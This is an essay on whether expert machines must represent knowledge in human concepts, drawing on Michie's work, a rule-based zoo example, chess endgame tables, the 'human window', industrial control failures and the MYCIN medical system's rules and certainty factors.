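# Must expert machines represent knowledge as human experts do? Rules, learned representations and human understanding

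## Two ways to give a machine expertise, and what it means to use it

An expert machine is a computer program that does work for which people normally need long training, such as diagnosing an infection, tracing a fault in an electrical transformer or playing out a chess endgame. The program must contain knowledge of the task. The form this knowledge takes is called its *representation*, which may be a list of rules, a table of answers or the numbers inside a neural network. There are two broad ways to supply the knowledge. People can write it down, usually as if-then statements that a programmer draws up with an expert, or another program can build it from examples or practice, which is how nearly all current AI systems are made.

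People who use an expert machine may need to check it, correct it or learn from it, as well as get answers from it. From the late 1970s, Donald Michie, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argued that they can do so only if the machine represents its knowledge in human concepts. His argument involves several questions, which a toy example helps to separate.

### One small zoo, three representations

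A *rule* pairs one or more conditions with a conclusion to draw, or an action to take, when the conditions hold. A *rule-based system* is a program whose knowledge is a set of rules. Most programs called *expert systems* were rule-based, though definitions varied. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, required an expert system to give good advice from stored human knowledge and to explain its decisions on demand. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, emphasized that the knowledge should be explicit. They observed that an ordinary payroll program contains the tax rules but builds them into its instructions, so a programmer who wanted tax advice from the same knowledge would have to recode it.

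Research groups built expert systems for chemistry and medicine in the 1970s, and companies adopted them in the 1980s. One successful system, R1, checked and completed customers' orders for computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation. It grew from about 750 rules in 1980 to about 3,500.

The zoo is an old classroom example. Winston (1992) used animal identification in the programs for a textbook chapter on rules, and a course file at MIT, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contains fifteen rules for it. Three of them, in plain English, are:

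- If an animal has hair, it is a mammal.
- If a mammal has pointed teeth, claws and forward-pointing eyes, it is a carnivore.
- If a carnivore has a tawny colour and dark spots, it is a cheetah.

The file also describes an animal named Swifty, which has hair, pointed teeth, claws, forward-pointing eyes, a tawny colour and dark spots. The *inference engine*, the part of the program that applies the rules, compares every rule's conditions with these facts. At first only the hair rule fits, so the engine adds the fact that Swifty is a mammal. The carnivore rule then fits, and once the engine has added that Swifty is a carnivore, the cheetah rule fits too.

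The program can give reasons for its conclusions with little extra work, because it keeps a record of each rule it applied and the facts that satisfied it. If a keeper asks how it reached "cheetah", it prints the facts behind the last rule: carnivore, tawny, dark spots. If the keeper then asks how it reached "carnivore", it prints the facts behind that earlier rule. Asked why claws mattered, it prints the conclusion that the claws helped to establish. Patrick Winston works through such questions in a lecture that MIT OpenCourseWare publishes. Michie described this sort of explanation, a display of the rules used, as working "somewhat trivially but quite effectively".

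A *decision tree* does the same job with a branching series of questions, where each answer determines the next question. A tree for the zoo could start with whether the animal has feathers. If it doesn't, the next question is whether it has claws. If it does, the last question is whether it has black stripes. If so, it is a tiger; otherwise it is a cheetah. Other branches sort the birds and separate the zebra from the giraffe. The tree identifies Swifty as a cheetah in three questions, and the path (no feathers, claws, no black stripes) serves as the printed reason. As Michie noted, a tree is logically equivalent to a conditional expression in a programming language, so anyone can rewrite each path as a rule.

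But the tree and the rules do not contain the same knowledge. The tree has no categories for mammals or carnivores, and it does not test for spots. Pumy, another animal in the file, is the same as Swifty but without the spots. The fifteen rules identify Pumy as a carnivore but not as any particular species, while the tree classifies it as a cheetah.

A *neural network* works with numbers. Write 1 for each feature an animal has and 0 for each it lacks. A unit in the network multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes on the total, or 0 if the total is negative. Later units do the same with what the earlier ones pass on. Here is a very small network that picks out cheetahs, where a positive final score means "cheetah":

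- A = max(0, teeth + claws + eyes − 2)
- score = 2A + tawny + spots − 3

For Swifty, A is 1 and the score is 2 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 1. Stretch, the file's giraffe, is also tawny with dark spots, but lacks the teeth, claws and eyes, so A is 0 and the score is −1. Pumy scores 0. Unit A is above zero only when all three carnivore features are present, so one could fairly label it "carnivore". Now take a different network:

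- B = max(0, teeth + spots − 1)
- C = max(0, claws + tawny − 1)
- score = B + C + eyes − 2

Swifty scores 1 again. Both networks give a positive score only to animals with all five features, so their verdicts are always the same. But unit B stands for "pointed teeth together with dark spots", a category that is of no use to zoologists.

A person chose these weights, but in practice a training program sets them. It starts from arbitrary weights, compares the network's answers with the right ones over many examples, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Since neither network makes any errors, reducing error does not favor the one with the carnivore unit. Large networks have billions of weights, and finding out what their units stand for is a research problem.

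### The matching claim and the rules claim

The *matching claim* is that people can use an expert machine properly only if it represents the task as human experts do. Michie and Johnston (1984) argued in *The Creative Computer* that people and machines "must share the same mental structures" to talk to each other, and that the machines' structures will have to change because nobody can change people's. On this view, the network with unit A is a candidate for use and the network with units B and C is not, even though both give the same answer for every animal.

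The *rules claim* goes further. It holds that only rule-based programming, with people writing the rules, can give a machine such a representation.

Michie accepted the matching claim but rejected the rules claim. By 1984 his laboratory had given up asking experts to state their rules, because he found that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words. Experts supplied example decisions instead, and a program worked out rules from them. The expert then considered whether she understood the rules and could check them in her head. If not, she could edit them or add examples and run the program again. Michie therefore required rules that suited a human mind, without requiring a human to write them. He still expected the result to be symbolic, as *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) notes. Someone more liberal could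 drop that expectation too, and accept a trained network as long as it had something like unit A inside.

Rules don't guarantee that a machine represents knowledge as human experts do, either. "If an animal has pointed teeth and dark spots, it is of type B" is a well-formed rule, but it doesn't explain what type B is. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie wrote that reducing a complex problem to something people can follow takes "more than simply following a symbolic paradigm"; usually someone has to break the problem into meaningful parts. Even sensible rules may not be the ones an expert uses. Winston told his students that expert systems should be called "rule-based novice systems", because they lack common sense and don't draw on earlier cases the way a trained doctor does.

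The matching claim still has defenders. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that in many settings, especially high-stakes ones, AI systems should reason as their users do and report that reasoning faithfully. Their standard is the user, who may not be an expert. *Alignment Games* (2026) disagrees. It argues that people need a description of the interpretation currently guiding the system's behaviour, in a form they can inspect and repair, and that the system need not have human-like concepts to provide this. Michie and Johnston rejected the closest equivalent of their day, a friendly front end on an alien program, comparing it to handing out telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower. *Alignment Games* is open to this complaint because it grants that an AI's explanations need not reveal its internal processing. Its worked examples also reinterpret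 breakdowns in earlier systems without showing that the proposed repairs would have been the best ones.

### Acting, refuting, correcting, learning

Much of this disagreement depends on what "use" means. The least demanding use is to act on the output. A keeper who reads "cheetah" and puts Swifty in the cheetah house needs to know how often the program is right, but not how it works. Michie and Johnston accepted this for tasks of low to middling complexity. In their example, a project director whose scheduling program outperforms him will have little desire to examine how it works. For this kind of use the matching claim looks too strong, and even Michie limited it to tasks that are complex or carry heavy responsibility.

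Overseeing a machine is harder, because the overseer has to be able to overrule it. Michie and Johnston wanted decisions to be "not only scrutable but refutable", and gave the example of an officer who must be able to ask an air defence system for the basis of its missile warning. Suppose a lion in the zoo has rolled in mud. A keeper who finds "dark spots" among the printed reasons for classifying it as a cheetah can look at the animal and reject the verdict. The decision tree also classifies the lion as a cheetah, but its printed reasons (no feathers, claws, no stripes) are all true, so checking each one reveals no error. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues for the US defence research agency DARPA, draws two further requirements from research on teamwork. A machine that works alongside people should be predictable, and they should be able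 to direct it. Long experience with a machine might let people predict and direct it to some extent without seeing how it works inside.

To correct a machine is to change it so that the next case comes out right. The MIT file happens to contain a fault to practise on. Its rules for recognising birds record the fact "class is bird", but the ostrich rule has the condition "class is a bird". An engine that matches word for word will never apply it. So Sandy, a flightless black-and-white bird with long legs and a long neck, comes out as a penguin, since the file also lists Sandy as a swimmer. Anyone who reads the rules can find the stray word and delete it. (Sandy then satisfies both rules, which is another problem.)

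Bobrow and colleagues saw the same advantage at industrial scale. Three earlier attempts at R1's task had failed, partly because it was hard to see how the pieces of a conventional program interacted and to change them, though R1 itself remained expensive to maintain. People can also correct a machine without readable rules, by adding examples of the failure and training it again. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that a system should be able to use a user's account of what went wrong, and a corrected example meets that condition for any network, whatever its units stand for. But whoever supplies the example cannot easily see what else the retraining has changed. As a middle course, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes networks in which a user can overrule a predicted concept, such as "carnivore", and the final answer then follows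 from the correction. This works only if the network has such a concept.

The last use is to learn from the machine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a scale that Michie proposed in 1988 for testing this. A weak learning program improves its own predictions. A strong one also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An *ultra-strong* one communicates what it has learned so well that people who study it perform measurably better than people who have studied only the training examples. Rules that merely look clear do not meet this last standard until people have learned from them.

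### Vocabulary, structure and size

"As human experts do" can also mean several things. A machine can share the experts' vocabulary if something inside it corresponds to each concept they would name. The rules and the first network have a counterpart to "carnivore", while the tree has only features that a visitor could see from the railings. Labels are weak evidence that a machine's concepts match the experts'. In a toy case in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, a model's concepts have Latin names, and the one labelled *unum*, "one", matches the English concept "zero". The translation is still sound from end to end, and only someone who probed the concepts would notice that the names were swapped.

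A machine can also follow the same order and structure of reasoning as a human expert, but sharing the expert's vocabulary does not ensure that it will. The engine that classified Swifty worked forward from facts. The same rules can also run backward from a guess. Winston gives the example of a mother whose child wants to know whether an animal is a cheetah. She asks herself what would have to be true of a cheetah and checks each point. Once the teeth, claws and eyes have shown that the animal is a carnivore, she does not ask whether it eats meat. The rules use the same words in both directions, but the questions come in a different order and some never come up. A zookeeper with twenty years' experience probably reasons in neither direction and recognizes a cheetah on sight.

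The third kind of likeness concerns limits of memory and calculation. A person can read fifteen rules on a page but could not take in fifteen million, even in the same plain words. Nor could anyone take in a printout of every line of play a chess program had examined, although a beginner would understand each move. Michie and Johnston put human short-term memory at about seven items, and gave the name *human window* to the range of program designs whose demands on memory and calculation stay within human reach. Vocabulary also matters, because a concept like "carnivore" makes the rules shorter. Without it, the cheetah and tiger rules would each have to list the teeth, claws and eyes.

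Four kinds of use and three kinds of likeness make twelve versions of the matching claim, and there is no reason to expect them to be all true or all false. For example, people may be able to refute a machine's decisions only if it shares their vocabulary, yet still learn from one that reasons in a very different order. Each case from chess, medicine, plant disease, language models and mathematics is therefore evidence only about the versions of the matching claim it tests. How each case bears on the rules claim depends instead on whether people wrote the machine's knowledge or a program learned it.

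## Chess endgame tables and the argument for human-like representations

Much of Michie's case for the matching claim starts from a chess demonstration at a computing conference in Toronto in 1977. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought a program that played only one ending, king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can force a win from nearly every starting position, and masters ordinarily win it against human opponents. Thompson's program played the side with the rook. Two International Masters took turns playing against it with the queen: Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. According to Michie and Johnston, every position the masters faced was winning, but neither won after many attempts.

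### "It's in the table"

The program's knowledge was an *answer table*, a complete list that pairs every possible situation in a task with the right action. To make one for a chess ending, a computer works backwards from every position in which the queen's side has given checkmate. It marks each position from which the queen's side can move into one of those. It then marks as lost each position in which every legal move by the rook's side leads to a marked position. The computer repeats these two steps until it finds nothing new to mark, and it records how far each position is from the end. In play, the rook's side picks the move that delays defeat the longest.

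Building such a table doesn't require knowing how to play the ending. Michie and Johnston compare it to finding square roots, which are awkward to calculate although squaring is easy. A schoolchild could square every number likely to come up, write down the results, and then find roots by looking them up.

Michie put the size of Thompson's table at about four million positions, while ChessBase, a chess software company, gives 1.9 million. Both figures are probably right. Four different pieces can stand on the board in 64 × 63 × 62 × 61 ways, or about 15.2 million. Turning the board round or reflecting it makes no difference in an ending without pawns, which divides the total by eight and leaves 1.9 million. Either side may have the move, and doubling for that gives 3.8 million. (A few of these arrangements are illegal, such as those with the kings on adjacent squares.)

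Chess players learn that the cardinal rule for defending this ending is never to separate king and rook, because the rook needs the king's protection from the queen. Thompson's program separated them repeatedly. Berliner and Day wanted to know its strategy, but the only answer anyone could give them was "It's in the table." They would have been happy with a remark such as "at this stage White must drive the enemy king to the edge of the board", but a list of positions and moves contains no stages or aims. Michie called the missing part a *conceptual interface*, a shared set of concepts in which a machine and a person can exchange questions and reasons. He was using the phrase by 1977 and put it in the title of a 1980 paper, *Problems of the Conceptual Interface Between Machine and Human Problem-Solvers*.

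To explain why two such strong players failed, Michie and Johnston draw on psychological studies by Alfred Binet and Adriaan de Groot. De Groot found that masters look no further ahead than ordinary players, usually six or seven half-moves and perhaps thirty positions in all. Their strength comes from a vast store of remembered patterns. A grandmaster who glimpses a position from a real game can set it up again from memory, but loses this ability if someone first shuffles the pieces at random. Michie and Johnston think Thompson's program put Berliner and Day at a similar disadvantage, since its moves fitted none of the patterns the two men knew.

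That is a plausible account of why the masters lost their way, but it is not yet an argument about representation. Nobody at Toronto gave the masters a second program that paired the same moves with a set of concepts, to test whether they would then win.

### From the chessboard to the matching claim

The argument that Michie and Johnston build on the episode has four steps:

1. Some tasks are so complex, or carry so much responsibility, that people must be able to question a machine's decisions and overturn them.
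2. People and machines can exchange questions and reasons only if they share mental structures.
3. People's mental structures cannot be changed.
4. So designers must change the machine's.

They add that the change must be made in how the program is built, because that determines whether its computations can be explained. They compare adding friendly messages to a program whose computations can't be explained to giving orthopaedic shoes to a patient whose trouble is in the hip. Thompson's table illustrates the problem. A programmer could have made it print "I am protecting my rook" before each move, but nothing in the table corresponds to protecting a rook, so the message would not have explained the move.

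The first step relies on a thought experiment. Two supervisors are watching an automatic system in a factory or an air defence centre when it does something that looks as strange as separating king and rook does in the chess endgame. They need to know whether it has broken down or found something clever. At Toronto this hardly mattered, because the table was always right and a strange move was always a good one. When a real control system does something strange, it may be right or wrong, and supervisors who cannot tell which have no sound basis for deciding whether to overrule it.

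### A steel mill and a nuclear reactor

Michie and Johnston thought this had already happened. In 1975 the Dutch steel company Hoogovens installed a highly automated mill at IJmuiden to roll hot steel slabs into thin strip. In such a mill the steel runs through a series of rollers, each faster than the one before, and errors in their speeds can bring the whole line to a costly stop. A computer controlled the line using accurate mathematical models, and operators stood by to override it. Output fell below that of plants with traditional controls. As van Emden and Vellino retell the story in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, the operators could not make sense of what the line was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when the computer was running well, and once they had learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have. Michie and Johnston quote a *New Scientist*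 report that some operators left their control posts altogether.

This is good evidence for the first step of the argument. Meddling and hanging back are opposite mistakes, but both come from being unable to tell a strange decision from a wrong one. It is weaker evidence for the second step. The mill's designers had also enclosed the path of the strip, so the operators could not see the steel they were rolling. The consultants who investigated wanted to bring the operators into closer touch with the process and give them displays that would help them understand the computer's decisions. That is a better front end, which Michie and Johnston call an insufficient remedy. Engineers had also written the control theory inside the computer, so at least some people could understand it. The operators didn't, which looks as much like a gap between operators and engineers as one between people and a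 machine.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, supports a different part of the case. A small valve stuck and shut off a supply of cooling water, the reactor core began to overheat, and between 100 and 200 alarms went off within the first few minutes. A presidential commission concluded that "inappropriate operator action" had turned an incident into a serious accident, and attributed the operators' actions to confusion. Another committee found that the displays, warning lights and printouts had made it impossible to tell what was wrong.

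The alarms at Three Mile Island reported measurements, and no expert machine had made a decision that anyone needed to refute. The shift supervisor understood the control room's terms and could say afterwards what the panel in front of him had been monitoring, but he could not take in a hundred or more messages at once. The accident is therefore evidence that a machine's output must suit the limits of human attention, but little evidence about whether its concepts must be human ones. Michie and Johnston themselves go on to use it as a warning against systems that give too much information. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction* reports that a 1982 study by Danny Kopec examined chess endings in which people could not follow a machine's help, and that the study cited Three Mile Island as a real disaster of this kind. Kopec and Michie also wrote a 1983 report together on the mismatch between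 machine representations and human concepts.

A third example in *The Creative Computer* is weaker. Over eight months in 1979 and 1980, the North American air defence centre sent out three false alerts of a Soviet missile attack. An operator had loaded a training tape by mistake, a chip had failed, and someone had apparently tried to reproduce the chip failure as a test. None of the alerts involved a machine's reasoning, and all were over within minutes.

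### The human window, in two versions

Thompson's table was useless to Berliner and Day because it gave them too little information, but a program can also fail by giving too much. Conventional chess programs look ahead by searching a branching tree of possible moves and replies. If someone asks such a program why it chose a move, it can print the whole tree, which Michie and Johnston say may hold a million or a hundred million positions.

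They place programs on a scale between two extremes. Look-up programs need an enormous memory and hardly any calculation, while look-ahead programs need hardly any memory and an enormous amount of calculation. The human window is the narrow band in between, where both memory and calculation are within human capacity.

To show how narrow it is, they estimate the brain's capacities, with a margin of error of about 50 percent. A person doing intellectual work makes about 18 mental discriminations a second. If checking one position takes a single discrimination, which is a generous assumption, a tree of a million positions takes 1,000,000 ÷ 18 ≈ 55,600 seconds, or more than 15 hours without a break. With the margin of error, the range is 10 to 31 hours. A hundred million positions would take about 64 days, while De Groot's thirty would take less than two seconds.

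The same estimates are much less damning for the table. It takes 22 bits to pick out one position among four million, and perhaps five more to specify the move, so the whole table comes to about 110 million bits. Michie and Johnston estimate that a person can store up to 10¹⁰ bits by the age of fifty, and the table would fill about one percent of that. Memorising it at their rate of 30 bits a second would be impractical, since it would take six weeks without sleep. But size cannot be the table's only problem, because someone who had memorised it would play the ending perfectly and still be unable to say why any of her moves was good.

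Van Emden and Vellino's version of the human window deals with this better. They call a program *human-executable* if a person could carry out its steps, and *human-intelligible* if a person could see how those steps serve the goal. The table is human-executable, since a person could print it like a telephone directory and look up each move, but it is not human-intelligible. A full search is human-intelligible, because it contains only the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one player is bad for the other, which anybody can understand. But it is not human-executable, because nobody could carry it out over more than a few moves. The human window contains the programs that are both.

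### Four programs for one ending

Van Emden and Vellino describe four ways to program the queen against rook endgame. The table and the full search are the extremes, and the other two lie between them.

One of these starts from the table and shrinks it. Take all the positions for which the table recommends the same move, *m*:

pos(*m*) = { *p* : the table pairs position *p* with move *m* }

A learning program then looks for features that all these positions have and no others do. If it finds them, a single rule ("if the position has these features, play *m*") replaces all those entries.

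The fourth program divides the search into smaller ones. A chess expert splits the ending into subgames, each with a goal that makes the rest of the win easier, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The program uses rules to recognise which subgame a position belongs to, and searches only as far as that subgame's goal. In 1976, Michie designed a language for giving a chess program this sort of advice.

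Dividing the search saves a lot of work because a tree grows exponentially with its depth. With *b* choices at each turn and *d* turns to go, there are *b*^*d* lines of play to examine. Dividing the ending into *k* equal subgames reduces this to *k* × *b*^(*d*/*k*). If, for illustration, each player always has five choices and the win is sixty turns away, a full search requires examining 5⁶⁰ lines, or about 10⁴². With six subgames of ten turns, each has just under ten million lines, which would still take a person six days at 18 a second. With fifteen subgames of four turns, each has 625 lines and would take 35 seconds. So the goals have to be close together. But a person can keep track of only so many subgames, and van Emden and Vellino accept that a very fine division would no longer be human-executable.

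| Program | Memory | Calculation | Could a person carry it out? | Could a person see why it works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of positions and moves | Most | Least | Yes | No |
| Search of the whole game tree | Least | Most | No | Yes |
| Rules from features to moves | Between | Between | Yes | If the features mean something to a player |
| Rules from features to subgames, then a short search | Between | Between | If the subgames are few enough | Yes |

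Van Emden and Vellino place both of the middle programs inside the human window. They argue for this without having asked anyone to play from the programs, and their argument is weaker for the program that shrinks the table. A learning program may well find features that sort the positions correctly but correspond to nothing a chess player has ever noticed. The resulting rules would be short and easy to apply but meaningless, like the zoo rule about animals of "type B". Counting bits and discriminations would not reveal the problem. Whether a program falls inside the second version of the window depends on its vocabulary as well as its size.

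### How much do people and machines have to share?

The second step of the argument, that exchanging reasons requires shared mental structures, looks too strong. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera (2022), in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, take up the Toronto story and Michie's demand that people be able to refute a machine's decisions. They then discuss a system for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Neural networks estimate how likely an image is to show various features that radiologists have names for, such as air-space opacification, a clouding of the lung. A decision tree learned from data then uses these features to reach a verdict.

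In one case the system's verdict was "not Covid", partly because the probability of opacification was low. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation missed an opacity in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid. Over thirty test images he judged 17 of the system's explanations sufficient, 5 incomplete and 8 incorrect. There is no reason to think that the networks detect an opacity in the way he does. He could refute the explanations because they used his terms at the point where he and the machine met, and whatever went on below that point did not stop him. (A second radiologist objected to a different set of explanations, so it also matters which human's concepts a designer has in mind.)

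Some exchanges between a person and a program need even less common ground. Thompson's table covers every position, so Berliner could have asked what would happen if the rook stayed beside its king, and the program could have played out the quicker loss, with nothing shared between them but the moves of chess. Van Emden and Vellino make a similar point about a grandmaster who consults a strong chess program. If his move is a mistake, the program need only show him the reply that punishes it. If his move is reasonable but the program has found a better one, showing him that move probably won't change his mind, and he will want reasons. A very small shared vocabulary is enough for people to refute single decisions and have their own refuted, but they need a richer one to get a plan that carries over to the next position.

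*A Model for Intelligible Interaction* reads Michie's later work in this more relaxed way, as allowing a learning system any internal representation provided that the explanations it gives people fall within the human window. This gives up much of what *The Creative Computer* asked for, which was to restructure the entire way in which programs solve problems. It is also open to the old complaint about front ends, that if the explanation has no connection with the computation, refuting the explanation does not challenge the decision. The X-ray system avoids this complaint because its tree decided from the named features, so an error about opacification was an error in the reasoning that led to the verdict. A separate program that made up a plausible explanation afterwards would still be open to it. Michie and Johnston's point about depth therefore holds in a weaker form, in which the part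 people inspect must be part of what produces the decision but need not be all of it.

Another difficulty with sharing the experts' mental structures is that trained experts have no introspective access to the brain procedures that encode their skill, as Michie (1990) wrote in *Lighthill 17 years on*. This problem led him to learning rules from examples. A machine that copied Berliner's store of patterns exactly might be as unable to explain queen against rook as Thompson's table was. A conceptual interface needs the concepts experts use to talk to one another, which may differ from those they use to play.

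### People can change too

The third step is the claim that people's mental structures cannot be changed. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne tested it, in effect, by playing the side with the queen against Belle, a chess program equipped with the table for this ending. A game is drawn if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, and Browne failed to win in time. According to *Browne v Belle*, DavidMMIX's notes on the two games, he conceded the draw after 45 moves. He then prepared for a rematch and, as Rubery recounts in the newspaper column *Mark Rubery Chess*, won the rook on move 50. DavidMMIX writes that he did this in the last sixteen moves by repeated *zugzwang*, which means putting the opponent in a position that would be safe if the opponent did not have to move.

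Browne improved between the two games, although the table did not change. He beat a machine that had no way to explain any ideas to him. But one grandmaster's success on the last permitted move does not prove that this kind of learning is easy. A later experiment with two bishops against a knight examines the question more carefully.

Michie and Johnston's own book contains more evidence against the premise. Chess masters learn the patterns they remember through study. Alexander Aitken, an Edinburgh mathematician and calculating prodigy, also acquired his number sense through study. When he met the number 1,961, he at once thought of it as 37 × 53, as 44² + 5² and as 40² + 19². Michie and Johnston also imagine chemists whose giant answer table gives correct results that nobody can explain. They write that the frustration might drive the chemists to invent new theories, which would be a good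 thing. In that case, the people would be the ones acquiring new concepts.

The premise is much more convincing about capacity than about vocabulary. Practice will not give anyone a working memory of a million items, and it did not make Aitken's actual arithmetic any faster than other people's. But either side can adapt its vocabulary, since a machine can use the concepts people already have, or people can learn new ones from it. Which is better depends on how much time people have. Browne could prepare between games, while the operators at Three Mile Island had only minutes.

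### The technomorphic view

Michie and Johnston call the opposing position the *technomorphic* view. It holds that computers can calculate quickly and store information easily, while brains can do neither. The best way to do a task depends on how easy calculation and storage are, so the best method for a machine will and should differ from the best method for a person. Anatoly Karpov, then world chess champion, could not hold a tree of a million positions in his head, and leading meteorologists cannot solve partial differential equations in theirs. On the technomorphic view, programmers have no reason to copy these defects.

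Vlaanderen (1994), in *The Mismatch Between Human and Machine Knowledge*, defends part of this view. She points out that tools seldom resemble what they replace; nobody calls wheels artificial legs. She calls the urge to model artificial intelligence on human intelligence the "imitation fallacy". But she doesn't accept every method that works. People deal with an expert system constantly while building and consulting it, so she wants its way of handling information to be compatible with theirs, which doesn't require the two to be alike.

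Michie and Johnston agree with the technomorph about efficiency but reply that it is not the only criterion. They conclude that "performance must be sacrificed for the sake of transparency". They think this sacrifice is acceptable because machines keep getting cheaper while human labour does not.

Cheaper machines can make up for a loss of performance if "performance" means computing time and memory, but not if it means getting the right answer. Thompson's program was strong partly because it made moves that broke the players' cardinal rule of keeping the king and rook together. If it had always followed that rule, its moves would have been easy to explain, but it would have lost sooner. In a hospital, a similar loss of performance would mean fewer correct diagnoses.

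In a 1982 *Computer Journal* paper that van Emden and Vellino quote, Michie passes over this problem by assuming a range of "equally complete and correct" programs that differ only in how they balance calculation against memory. If one of these falls inside the human window, then transparency requires only extra computing. Van Emden and Vellino think it might even save money, because a program near either end of the range can save a lot of one resource by using a little more of the other. The cheapest computer that could play the ending would therefore run something from the middle, such as the rules or the subgames. They admit that this works only in an idealised market, since the cheapest computer anyone can buy has room for the whole table.

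A more serious weakness is that a compact program need not be comprehensible. The full game of chess has about 10⁵⁰ legal positions, far too many for any table, so every strong program has to condense its knowledge somehow. Such programs were already beating nearly all human players when van Emden and Vellino wrote, but the two knew of none that could also explain its moves well enough to pass for a human player.

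Whether a fully correct program exists inside the human window therefore has to be settled task by task, and according to van Emden and Vellino, Michie thought so too. If there is none, somebody has to choose between accuracy and oversight. Srinivasan and colleagues describe PEIRS, a system whose design favoured oversight. It helped pathologists to interpret laboratory results and held its knowledge as rules with exceptions. Whenever pathologists rejected one of its conclusions, they also guided the correction. PEIRS grew to about 2,000 rules over some four years of routine use, through just the kind of partnership Michie wanted. But every rule came from a pathologist, in a vocabulary fixed at the outset, so in principle PEIRS could never reach a conclusion that its users would not have reached themselves.

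This gives little support to the rules claim, which Michie and Johnston did not make. They praised rule-based expert systems because their designers meant them to work with human concepts, but called them only "a start" and asked for more research on the conceptual interface. Two of the four programs for queen against rook use rules, and in one of those a learning program could extract the rules from Thompson's table without a chess player dictating them. The argument from Toronto requires that a chess player can understand the rules, whoever or whatever wrote them.

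## MYCIN: medical rules that worked but did not teach

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating meningitis and blood infections. Specialists in infectious disease supplied its rules, in the terms doctors use with one another. MYCIN is therefore a test of whether rules in an expert's vocabulary are enough to make a machine intelligible, so that people can question it, correct it and learn from it. The Stanford group found that the program could choose drugs about as well as specialists, but that students could not learn from its rules. The group also worked out in some detail what the rules were missing.

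Doctors usually have to start treating such infections before the laboratory has identified the organism, so they choose drugs that cover the most likely causes and the most dangerous ones. Earlier programs for medical diagnosis had mostly used statistics, and MYCIN's builders wanted to see whether rules would work. The program grew to about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts in tables, and it listed 120 organisms as possible causes.

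### Working backwards from a goal

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, prints several of the rules. Rule 543 has four conditions:

- the infection is meningitis;
- only circumstantial evidence is available (the patient's history, for example, but no laboratory sighting of the organism);
- the infection is bacterial;
- the patient is receiving corticosteroids.

If all four hold, there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or a third bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

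MYCIN ran its rules backwards, like the mother in Winston's zoo example. Its goal was to recommend a treatment, which required knowing the likely organisms, so it collected every rule that drew a conclusion about organisms and tried each in turn. To try rule 543, it had to find out whether the patient was receiving corticosteroids. One rule said that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received them. Another said that a patient who is not a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences, is not immunosuppressed. No rule could establish whether the patient was a compromised host, so the program printed that as a question. If the answer was no, MYCIN concluded that the patient was not immunosuppressed and therefore had not received corticosteroids.

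A doctor could type WHY instead of answering a question from MYCIN. The program then printed the rule that required the answer, in this case the one about immunosuppression. A second WHY brought up the rule about corticosteroids, and a third brought up rule 543, along with the conditions the program had already established. Doctors could type HOW to see the basis for a conclusion. When a doctor used it to check why MYCIN had concluded that the patient had not received steroids, the program displayed the rule it had used and the last question it had asked the doctor.

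However, Clancey points out that MYCIN treated WHY only as a request for the rule in which the current goal appeared. A doctor who wanted to know why anyone should believe the rule could not find out.

### Adding up uncertain evidence

The numbers in rule 543 are *certainty factors*. A certainty factor lies between −1 and 1 and expresses how far the conditions of a rule should raise or lower belief in its conclusion. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN group's book about the project, a positive factor roughly corresponds to

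(P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

where P(h) is the probability of the conclusion beforehand and P(h | e) is its probability given the evidence. The factor is therefore the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Evidence that raises a probability from 0.2 to 0.6 removes half of the doubt, so its factor is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

When two rules support the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combines them like this:

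combined factor = *x* + *y* − *xy*  (if both are positive)

Suppose the patient on corticosteroids is also an alcoholic. Rule 535 gives alcoholism in an adult with bacterial meningitis a factor of 0.2 for *E. coli*, so the total is 0.4 + 0.2 − (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.52. The first rule removes 40 percent of the doubt and the second removes 20 percent of what is left. If the doctor had reported the alcoholism with a certainty of 0.5, the second rule would have contributed 0.1 and the total would have been 0.46.

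Two negative factors combine in the same way with the signs reversed, which gives *x* + *y* + *xy*. For factors of opposite sign, MYCIN originally subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. Eight or nine supporting rules might together give 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 could then cut the result to 0.199, just below the 0.2 threshold under which MYCIN disregarded a conclusion. From about 1977 the program divided the sum of the two factors by 1 − min(|*x*|, |*y*|). In this example that gives 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99, so the opposing rule barely lowers the result.

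The philosopher Patrick Suppes pressed MYCIN's designers to say whether they were modelling how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, records that they answered "neither". They wanted good decisions that doctors could follow. The certainty factors were hard to interpret, however, because they mixed likelihood with danger, and a doctor who saw a high one could not tell how much each had contributed. In burned patients, for example, the experts gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics.

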